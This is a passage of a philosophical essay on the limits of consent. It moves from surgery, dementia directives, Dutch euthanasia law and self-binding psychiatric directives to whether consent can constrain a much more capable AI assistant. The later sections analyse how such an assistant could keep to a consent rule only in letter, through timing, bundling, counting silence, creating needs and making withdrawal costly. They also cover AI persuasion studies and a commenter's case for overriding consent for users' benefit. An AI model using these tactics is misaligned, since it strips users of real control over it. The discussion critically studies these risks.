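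If the two results had depended on whether each surgeon did the kind of thing his patient had agreed to, they would have been reversed. The ear surgeon did much the same operation his patient had agreed to, for much the same purpose, on the other ear. The abdominal surgeon did a different procedure on a different organ, for a condition unrelated to appendicitis. A defender of the test could redescribe the acts as "operating on the left ear" and "treating disease in the abdomen", but the test itself gives no reason to prefer those descriptions.

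The urgency of treatment doesn't fully distinguish the cases either. An ovarian cyst can grow until it holds six to eight quarts of fluid, but the court described this as trouble the patient might have in the future. Waiting would have meant opening her abdomen a second time, and hardly anyone would choose a second operation just to have a cyst treated a few weeks later. The ear patient would have needed another anaesthetic, but she could first have decided whether to risk her hearing in an ear that had never bothered her, a risk about which reasonable people could disagree.

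This seems the best defence of both results, but the North Carolina court adopted a different rule. Its rule would let a surgeon who judged that good surgery required removing a patient's ovaries do so while she was unconscious, even if she had hoped to have children and would have preferred to try something else first. The court also overlooked a simple precaution. A patient can't foresee a particular cyst, but a surgeon who knows that he often finds something unexpected can ask her beforehand what she would want him to do about it.

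### Dementia and the earlier self

A patient under anaesthetic will probably wake up with the same values she had before, but someone with advanced dementia won't recover her old outlook. What she seems to want now may conflict with her advance directive, the instructions she wrote for when she could no longer decide.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow a patient's advance directive even if she now seems happy living with dementia. He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student remembered as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now develops a life-threatening but curable illness, her doctors must choose between following the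 document and treating her.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in living a life one considers good, with the relationships, projects and convictions that give it meaning. People often sacrifice the first for the second, for example by giving up comfort and sleep to nurse a parent. Dworkin thinks we should respect people's choices mainly because choosing lets them shape their lives by their own values, even when they choose badly. Margo can no longer do this, but she could when she signed the document, so her present enjoyment doesn't cancel it.

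Dworkin also thinks that following the document is best for Margo, because she still has critical interests even though she can no longer think about them. Treating her would give her years of a life she considered worse than death. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) explain in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that critical interests always take priority on this account, however happy the patient is.

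The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that many people don't live by a lifelong plan and care a lot about ordinary enjoyment. They also write directives without knowing much about what dementia would be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise them. Dresser would give more weight to the patient doctors can actually help or harm. Margo enjoys her days, and following her directive would end them for the sake of values she no longer has in mind.

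Wijsbek and Nys answer that people can learn about dementia from relatives who have it. They also point out that some people aren't mainly afraid of suffering. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh writes that enjoying the Teletubbies, a television programme for toddlers, would be the culmination of the horror for him. People who end up in wheelchairs often find life better than they expected, and they can reconsider their old view. But on den Hartogh's account, someone with severe dementia has lost sight of her values without reconsidering or rejecting them.

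That is a good answer to the claim that Margo has changed her mind, but it doesn't show that her present happiness doesn't matter. A person can have an interest in enjoying tomorrow without ever having thought about it, as a small child does.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted more of Dworkin's theory but thought it applied to fewer patients than he did. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), she argued that people can value things without being able to survey their whole lives. Someone who values an activity believes it is worth doing and would think it a mistake to stop caring about it. Jaworska describes a man with Alzheimer's, known as Dr B, who was proud of taking part in a research project and regarded the games at his day centre as filler. He still had values, though he needed help to act on them. If such a patient's current values conflict with an old directive, Dworkin's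 own reasons for respecting choice support following the current values.

Jaworska's argument is probably the strongest reply for people in the middle stages of dementia. It helps less with the last stages, when a patient may have only likes and dislikes. Carers will also find it hard to tell when a patient has moved from one stage to the other.

Refusing treatment in advance also differs from requesting an intervention. Wijsbek and Nys argue that treating someone against her will violates her autonomy, but declining to kill her does not, because patients have no right to be killed by a doctor. So Margo's directive could oblige her doctors to withhold treatment, while a directive asking for a lethal injection would at most permit them to give it.

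### Parfit's young Russian nobleman

Another objection is that the person who signed the directive no longer exists. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as continuing memories and intentions. Since a patient with severe dementia has few such connections to her earlier self, one could conclude that someone else signed her directive. Wijsbek and Nys reply that she is the same human being, even if she has lost most of what made her the person she was. Her family don't think a stranger has taken her place, and she wrote the directive about her own future.

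One of Parfit's examples in the same book concerns a change of values without any illness. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. He tells her that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

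Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe that she is still bound to the young man she loved, and that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to somebody else. Her loyalty is understandable, but it would be alarming to apply the same reasoning to consent in general. The older man understands the document and has reasons for rejecting it. If he had instead consented as a young man to a vasectomy at 45, a surgeon could hardly perform it over his protests because he used to be more idealistic. The argument for following his earlier wishes is stronger in the case of the land, because his wife made a promise and the peasants stand to lose something. Consent to an intervention on one's own body usually gives nobody else a comparable claim.

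Unlike the nobleman, Margo can't understand and reject what she signed. The case for following an earlier decision is therefore stronger when someone has lost the ability to decide than when they have used that ability to change their mind.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 the Dutch doctor Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent 12 years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still reasonably aware. She said she definitely didn't want to go into an institution for people with dementia. She also signed a standard clause accepting the risk that a doctor might act on her request even though she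 would have changed her mind if she had been fully conscious.

In 2015 she updated the directive to ask for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. This created a problem, because she might have wanted euthanasia only if she could ask for it herself when the time came. According to Wijsbek and Nys, she probably changed the wording because her doctor had told her about the Dutch medical association's rule, then in force, that patients must confirm such a request just before euthanasia.

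Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She had worked with children all her life, and she treated the other residents as pupils and became distressed when they disobeyed. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and Mrs Cornel never said yes.

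Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month and consulted her family, the staff and two independent doctors. They agreed that she was suffering unbearably and couldn't make the decision herself. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. During the injection of a coma-inducing drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends first reported her movement as physical resistance but interpreted it as a reflex, and an anaesthetist later supported that interpretation.

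Dutch institutions disagreed about whether this was lawful. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst's *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (2019), a review committee found the directive ambiguous and objected to the hidden sedative. It thought doctors should take physical resistance seriously even from a patient who can't understand euthanasia. The medical disciplinary court gave Arends a warning because it thought the act was too grave for a doctor to rely on an interpretation of an unclear directive. In 2019 a criminal court acquitted her. It considered the directive alongside the patient's years of conversations with her family and doctors, and saw no point in asking the patient to confirm a request she could no longer understand.

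The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains why the court upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision. A doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if it specifically covers that situation and all the other legal requirements are met, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may consider the circumstances as well as the wording, much as Dougherty's account of consent uses all the available evidence of what someone meant. But they must not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one she described.

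The ruling therefore doesn't decide Margo's case. As Asscher and van de Vathorst point out, Dutch law requires the patient's earlier wishes and her present interests to support the same act, and a contented patient isn't suffering unbearably. They would go further and allow euthanasia based on the directive alone. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors took out newspaper advertisements saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

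Mrs Cornel's directive and her present values also had something in common. She had asked to die when she could no longer live with her husband, and in the nursing home she spent her nights searching for him. If that counts as valuing him in Jaworska's sense, her present attachment partly supports what she had written. But it doesn't follow that she now wanted euthanasia, and her answer that it would be going too far is some evidence that she didn't.

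The Dutch Supreme Court's ruling is least satisfactory on sedation. Under it, a patient's behaviour can show that a request no longer applies, but a doctor may also give medication beforehand because the patient might behave irrationally. A sedated patient can't give the doctor any such sign. The best defence is that the doctor should have looked for signs during weeks of observation, as Arends did, and that a patient who struggles against a needle may only be frightened by it. But that makes the earlier observation the main safeguard, and a doctor who did it badly would learn nothing from the patient on the day.

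Cases like this are rare. The news site 444.hu reports in *Hollandiában tavaly több mint 10 ezren haltak meg eutanázia által* (2026) that 499 people with dementia died by euthanasia in the Netherlands in 2025, and that the review committees examined 11 cases in which the patient could no longer decide. NL Times' *Euthanasia for patients with dementia nearly triples since 2020* reports 170 deaths by euthanasia among people with dementia in 2020, and describes a man with Alzheimer's who chose to die before he lost the legal capacity to ask. People who do this avoid depending on someone else's reading of a directive, but they may give up months or years they would have enjoyed.

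### Asking to be overruled

Mrs Cornel accepted the risk that she might later feel differently. Some psychiatric patients go further and ask doctors to overrule a refusal they expect to make. This request is called a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A person with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that staff should take her to hospital and treat her if she becomes manic, whatever she says at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

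In 2017, researchers asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to stand "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral and 90 said no. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, Lancet Psychiatry, 2021) analyses written explanations from 565 of them. Of these, 82% were in favour, but 77% is the better measure of support because people with neutral views were much less likely to explain their answers.

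Among the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 (89%) said illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change they knew from experience. One who already used such a directive wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing the risk of suicide.

About half of the 65 opponents had practical concerns, such as a directive going out of date. Twenty-six said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same number raised objections of principle, such as a threat to human rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to treat it anyway.

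The survey can't show what most people with bipolar disorder think. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British women. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think such statements are a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. But many supporters had experienced coercion themselves. More than a third of those who gave reasons had been compulsorily detained in hospital, compared with a quarter of the opponents.

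The main philosophical objection is that an earlier self has no authority over a later one. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes, and it is hard to see how the promise could bind her. Being earlier also doesn't make a decision wiser. A person who signed a directive on Monday and rejects it on Friday has made two decisions, and people normally act on the later one.

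This objection succeeds if the person can still decide on Friday. The nobleman's wife would have had no right to lock him up for abandoning socialism. But most supporters in the survey seem to have assumed that doctors would use the directive only after the patient had lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. The directive would then supply a decision the patient can't make at the time, rather than overrule a second decision of the same standing.

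Self-binding directives also have an advantage over dementia directives, because the patient will probably recover. She can then say whether the treatment was what she wanted and rewrite the directive before the next episode. Someone who has been through several episodes knows what she is agreeing to, whereas nobody writing a dementia directive has experienced severe dementia.

Timing is the hardest practical question. Early treatment could prevent the most harm, but early in an episode the patient may still be able to decide. Gergel and colleagues describe a controversial model that would let doctors act on the directive regardless of the patient's capacity. Their respondents mostly imagined a clear line between being well and being unwell, which might make such a model unnecessary. But what patients see clearly in hindsight may be much less clear to a doctor who meets them during an episode.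 The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects this approach entirely and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. A ban would protect the opponents in the survey, but it would also prevent the supporters from getting help they had asked for.

### What the person would have said

Most people never write an advance directive, and existing directives often don't cover the decision a doctor faces, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review. Families and doctors therefore often ask what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this question from the claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. A better prediction helps answer the question but doesn't help establish that claim.

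The usual objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent, which is why the joyrider had no permission to take the anarchist's car. In "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017), the philosopher David Enoch argues that this objection holds for only one of two parts of autonomy. Hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own affairs, because the person hasn't said anything. But it can serve non-alienation, which means living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, because what a person would have agreed to can be good evidence of whether an intervention fits those commitments.

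For example, two unconscious patients might need blood, one of them a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids transfusions. Neither has said anything about this emergency. If the doctor knows that the Jehovah's Witness would have refused for deeply religious reasons, that is a reason not to transfuse, and it would be odd to dismiss it because the refusal is hypothetical. But if the patient is awake, the doctor has to ask. Enoch's account also suggests that predictions about shallow preferences matter less, because overriding such a preference hardly alienates a person from her own life.

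*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to make these predictions. Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier suggested a statistical predictor based on surveys, using facts such as a patient's age, religion and education. Critics thought it disrespectful to decide for someone based on what similar people want. The newer proposal is to train a model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and interviews. Relatives and doctors would consult the model's prediction but still make the decision.

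In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they haven't yet completed and formally tested a prototype. In the closest test, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained a program on survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland rather than on anyone's private writing. Its best average accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates for human surrogates, who get roughly a third of such predictions wrong.

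That result is encouraging for patients who have no relatives to speak for them, but nearly three in ten predictions were wrong. Accuracy figures can also mislead. If 70% of people would refuse a certain treatment, a program that always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time without using any information about the patient, but it will be wrong about every patient who wants the treatment.

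Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model predicted how people would answer questions about their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this model had a transcript of an interview with the person in its prompt. The proposed medical predictor would instead be trained on years of scattered material, which she expects to make it less accurate.

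Her main argument is that if a patient's writing contains clear evidence of what the patient would want, relatives should read that evidence themselves, and if it doesn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing. The model may present the result in the patient's style, so families could easily mistake it for something the patient believed. Training also strips away context, so the model may not distinguish a joke from a considered view or an old message from a recent one.

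A person's values may show in hundreds of small remarks that wouldn't persuade anyone individually, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. But ignoring the context of those remarks is a serious risk. Someone with bipolar disorder may have written thousands of messages while manic, and a model trained on them could predict the choice she most wanted doctors to ignore.

Marchegiani would rather have AI search the patient's records and quote her own statements, with their dates and sources, for relatives and doctors to interpret. This seems better than a bare prediction because they can check the quotations. Earp and colleagues suggest that their model could also support its predictions with evidence, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. Such evidence is useful only if the email exists and says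 that, so the family would need to see the email anyway.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that existing models leave out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in intensive care. A choice about a breathing tube may depend on whether the patient needs it for two days or for the rest of her life, and on whether her daughter can arrive before the doctors remove it.

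Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the model use its predictions to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it, which would avoid much of the trouble. If she thinks about the draft and approves it, her doctors will have her actual consent. But if she signs it after only skimming, the directive will record the model's guess about what she wants. That could be worse than having no directive, because the guess would look like her decision.

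Ana's assistant already holds the kind of material such a model would need. If she were unconscious, her writing could help her doctors, provided she had agreed to this use. While she is awake, the assistant can ask her.

### Where each limit goes wrong

These cases suggest four ways to limit what earlier consent can justify, but each wrongly allows some interventions and wrongly forbids others.

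| Consent covers an act only if... | Wrongly allows | Wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| It is the kind of act the person agreed to | The operation on the left ear, if "ear surgery" is the kind | Puncturing the cysts, if "removing the appendix" is the kind |
| The person could have foreseen it | A vasectomy on a man who predicted that he would change his mind and now refuses | Urgent treatment for a complication that no patient could have expected |
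| Its effects are reversible | Cutting a sleeping person's hair without asking | Amputating a crushed leg to save an unconscious accident victim |
| The person can't be asked now | Removing an unconscious patient's ovaries when the decision could wait | Treating a manic patient who can answer, but who asked doctors in advance to ignore her refusal |

The fourth limit needs the least change. "Can't be asked" should mean that the person can't understand the question and won't be able to in time. Under that definition, the surgeon must wait before removing the ovaries, and doctors may follow the manic patient's directive once she has lost the capacity to decide. The definition also explains why the nobleman can refuse the vasectomy.

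But a person's inability to answer doesn't give anyone permission. It only makes her earlier words more important, and somebody still has to work out what they cover, using the other limits as evidence. A patient who has agreed to one operation has probably accepted the small steps that go with it, but her silence about a permanent loss is a poor reason to cause one. Foreseeability matters most for directives, because someone who has described a situation in detail has given better guidance than someone who never imagined it.

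Margo's case is still difficult. She can't understand the question, she foresaw her situation exactly, and refusing treatment is a familiar kind of decision. Following her directive would be irreversible, but so would ignoring it, because she would then live the life she had asked not to live. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether to treat her, depending on whether they think her present happiness should count against what she wrote.

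## Can consent limit an AI system far more capable than the person who gives it?

While Ana is awake, her assistant can ask her before it does anything doubtful. This protects her only if her answer depends on what she wants. Suppose a much more capable version of the assistant takes over in two years and keeps working under the same permission. It has read everything she has written, and it can use a question's wording, the hour and the day she has had to predict her answer. She will say no to sleeping pills if it suggests them on Sunday morning and starts with the risks, but yes if it waits until Tuesday night and starts with the benefits. The assistant has to choose some time and some wording, so even if it means well, its choice largely settles her answer.

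*Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, describes the general problem of wanting to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of power, when you can change any sign of those wishes, "even inadvertently". Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in different settings, and who wonders whether the child can meaningfully choose anything.

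In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar sets greed and malice aside, because the difficulty remains even if the powerful party acts out of love. That party's power can come from physical force, allies, intelligence, speed or knowledge. Kumar also thinks it is too simple to inform people once and ask them to agree once, since they need room to change their minds and to notice things they couldn't have anticipated. The only solution may be to remove the difference in power, which Kumar doubts anyone can do completely.

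Some invented numbers show how a "yes" can lose its value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana really wants the pills. If she would say yes 90% of the time when she wants them and 10% of the time when she doesn't, the probability that she wants them, given a yes, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If the assistant chooses its moment so well that she would say yes 95% of the time when she wants them and 90% of the time when she doesn't, the same calculation gives about a 51% chance that she wants them when she says yes, so her yes is hardly evidence that she does.

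Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so an assistant that learned from their answers could start saving its doubtful requests for later, even if nobody intended it to.

### What a standing permission adds

Under a standing permission, the assistant decides what the permission covers and which acts are doubtful enough to ask about. It also influences the person who might later withdraw the permission.

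Permissions can widen through purpose, precedent and silence no matter who holds them, but a more capable system will find better arguments at each step. If a weak assistant claims that a concert endangers Ana's health, she can see that the reason is silly. A much stronger one may give a reason she can't fault, even though she never meant to give it control of her evenings. Its record of asking permission can also mislead her. She may see that she approved all 50 of its requests and never learn that it decided not to make a 51st.

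The assistant's influence on Ana is harder to detect. Kumar's list of real cases includes adaptive preferences, in which people come to want what is available to them. If Ana comes to like the quiet evenings the assistant has arranged, it would be risky to treat her gladness as approval of everything that led to it.

Forbidding manipulation would be only a partial remedy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses this process by deceiving them. A ban based on that distinction would cover an assistant that lied about the pills, but not one that told Ana only the truth while choosing the facts and their order to get a yes.

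In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes reviews several attempts to define the line between counsel and manipulation and finds none that would work for the kind of AI he studies. One compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. This doesn't separate the two, because a true fact about a medicine can also change what a patient wants. Another defines counsel as influence that moves people towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to think. Byrnes considers this more promising, but he doesn't know how to train a system to aim for it, or whether such reflection would have a definite result.

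A third proposal is that the AI should provide information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that an AI couldn't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the person understood it, and that beliefs and desires are entangled. He also argues that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to describe that person as choosing freely, because the system can trace each choice to causes, some of which it controls.

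In a comment on the post, the researcher John Wentworth argues for more optimism. A general intelligence probably solves problems by passing parts of them to sub-processes. If these sub-processes rewrote each other's goals whenever that helped with their own part, the whole system couldn't solve anything complicated. Capable minds must therefore contain some workable form of non-manipulation, which researchers might discover. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't show what that form is, and Byrnes replies that human thinking isn't divided into such separate parts.

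Byrnes seems right that nobody has a general definition yet, but a rule can still ban particular practices, as consumer law bans particular sales tactics without a theory of free choice.

### Keeping only to the letter of a consent rule

Suppose the assistant must obtain Ana's agreement before it does anything new. It could satisfy that rule in ways that give her little control.

| Method | What the assistant does | Why it seems to comply |
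|---|---|---|
| Asking at a weak moment | Requests access to her messages at 11 pm after a bad day | It asked, and she said yes |
| Bundling | Offers to reorder her medicine only if she also shares her messages | She accepted every term |
| Counting silence | Announces a change in item 38 of a weekly summary and waits three days | She had notice and didn't object |
| Creating the need first | Lets her friendships lapse, then offers to find her company | She wanted the help |
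| Making withdrawal costly | Stores her prescriptions and appointments in a form that only it can use | She can leave whenever she likes |

Bundling lets whoever has power over one part of a person's life use it to get agreement in another. A reply to *Consent across power differentials* makes this point about bosses who have relationships with employees. The boss's power over the employee's career affects the relationship, where it doesn't belong. If one assistant controlled Ana's medicine and a separate one handled her messages, neither could use the other's work as leverage to get her consent. Article 7(4) of the GDPR also makes it hard for a company to show that people consented freely if it makes a service conditional on consent to data use the service doesn't need.

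A less familiar way to weaken consent is to create the need that an offer meets. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) begins with a standard case of invalid consent, in which a man agrees to pay someone who has threatened to beat him up. His lack of good alternatives can't fully explain why his consent is invalid, because a patient with a crushed leg may have no good alternative to surgery and can still validly consent to it. The important difference is that the surgeon didn't crush the leg. An assistant that has let Ana's friendships lapse is somewhere between the surgeon and the man who made the threat. It hasn't threatened her, but it helped cause the loneliness that makes its offer attractive, so her acceptance carries less weight.

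Two works of fiction take these methods to an extreme. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer a free trial. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they gradually stop people from doing anything that might be dangerous. By the time people want to get rid of the humanoids, they can't. The humanoids operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy, including the man who invented them, who is content afterwards. In the end, the main character insists that he is perfectly happy because he is afraid they will operate on him too. People in the town would therefore report high satisfaction in a survey, whether because of surgery or fear.

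"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), fan fiction by a writer who uses the name Iceman, deals more directly with a consent rule. An AI sets out to copy human minds into a simulated world based on *My Little Pony*. Copying destroys the original brain, and the AI's maker has required it to get each person's agreement first. The AI obeys the rule and works out what will persuade each person. As more people leave, life gets worse for those who stay, which gives them another reason to agree.

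An author can make any argument persuade any character, so neither story is evidence of what a real system could do. But Iceman's AI shows a gap in the wording of the rule, which requires agreement but doesn't specify how the AI may obtain it.

### How well can AI systems influence people?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated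 topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The fourth experiment involved real money. After a conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, largely regardless of whether the claims were true, and people were very poor at noticing when a partner told them something false.

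Slow, covert influence has so far been much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

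This is more reassuring about an assistant that drops hints than about one that asks for permission, because a request for consent resembles the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But Ana expects her assistant to message her, and she has to read its messages to get her groceries and appointments.

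Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that strong results in persuasion studies haven't led to visible persuasion in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. This is a good reason not to expect today's chatbots to control their users, but it doesn't show that a request from a trusted assistant would have little effect.

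A warning may not help Ana much. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports a study in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a chatbot that researchers had biased. The participants' views moved towards the bias, and telling them about it before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

Most persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give, but the charity already had the first donation. A standing permission could also outlast the persuasion that produced it, so Ana could still be bound by a view she held for a week.

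All of these experiments concern politics or charity, and none involves a system with years of information about someone. They also test only the effect of what an AI writes. Ana's assistant can also change her circumstances, by choosing which invitations reach her or which clinic she visits, and this could influence her far more than eight weeks of hints.

### When withdrawal is no longer practical

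Ana might keep her full right to withdraw consent and still become unable to use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar process in whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, the systems no longer depend on people in this way, and people's votes and purchases influence them less. Workers whom AI can replace gain little by striking, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

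This argument doesn't require any AI system to seize power or deceive anyone. A firm that keeps close human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't, so each firm hands a little more over to AI. Training people for work that AI may soon do also becomes less worthwhile, which makes the handover harder to reverse.

Something similar could happen to Ana's permission. In the first year, the company that runs her assistant has to please her because she can easily leave. Ten years later, her clinic accepts bookings only from AI agents, because nearly all its patients use one, and she no longer knows how to manage her own prescriptions. She still has a button that ends the permission, but she can't see a doctor if she presses it. The company can now ignore most of her complaints, even though it didn't threaten her or plan this.

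Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence and perhaps die out. Their conclusion assumes that AI will outcompete people at nearly everything, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind also assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about withdrawal rests on much weaker assumptions, since one person can become dependent on a few essential services whatever happens to the rest of the economy. If a competitor's assistant could read Ana's records, she would no longer depend on this company, but she would still depend on having an assistant.

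### Hobbes, Locke and Mill on giving power away

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can take back power they have given to something stronger than themselves. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to authorise a sovereign. Each subject then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does, so no subject can accuse it of wronging them. Nor can they revoke its authority. The sovereign made no agreement with them that it could break, and if every subject could decide when its authority had ended, nobody could settle their disputes and the war would return. Hobbes did allow subjects to resist someone who comes to kill them, and he held that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them.

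John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) treats political power as a trust. A legislature holds power for certain purposes, and the people may remove it if it acts against those purposes. Locke says the people, who gave the trust, should also judge whether it has been broken. He thought it foolish for people to seek safety from one another by submitting to an absolute ruler, which he compared to avoiding polecats and foxes but agreeing to be devoured by lions.

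In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we normally let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, but this choice would end that liberty, and the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Mill also discussed, with reservations, Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

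Hobbes's main reason for making consent permanent hardly applies to Ana, because no war will break out if she dismisses her assistant. It applies better to a system that runs a hospital or a power grid, which one angry user shouldn't be able to shut down. But his argument for authorising a sovereign starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. He thought that irresistible power, such as God's, is enough to give a right to rule. By that reasoning, consent would play no part in limiting an AI system that nobody could resist.

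Locke's view suits an assistant better, because it makes power conditional on serving the person who gave it. But that condition works only if the person can recognise a breach and act on it. A king's subjects could compare their experiences without his help, and they could withhold the taxes and soldiers he needed. Ana may find a breach harder to recognise, because she may learn most of what she knows about her assistant from the assistant itself.

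Mill offers the most useful limit on consent. By his reasoning, Ana can let the assistant choose every meal for a month, but she can't validly agree never to choose again. This limit still allows self-binding directives, because a person can rewrite them between episodes.

### Should consent give way to benefit?

Some commenters on *Consent across power differentials* argue that consent should matter less as the gap in ability grows. One compares a superintelligence to a babysitter who distracts a baby before it gets into danger. Consent assumes that each of us is the best available judge of our own well-being. That is nearly always true among adults, but it might not be true if a much more intelligent system cared about us. The commenter would want such a system to offer people a choice when they could understand the options, and otherwise to keep them away from dangers too complex for them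 to judge. The same discussion quotes Richard Ngo's view that promoting someone's welfare makes sense mainly towards those much less capable than oneself, while helping someone pursue their own goals makes sense mainly towards equals. Kumar answers that he is very wary of this because of paternalism.

The babysitter argument depends on the assumption that the system wants what is good for the person. Ana's ability to refuse matters most when nobody can verify this. The proposal also lets the system decide which choices are too complex for her, so a system that wrongly thought concerts were bad for her could classify decisions about concerts as too complex.

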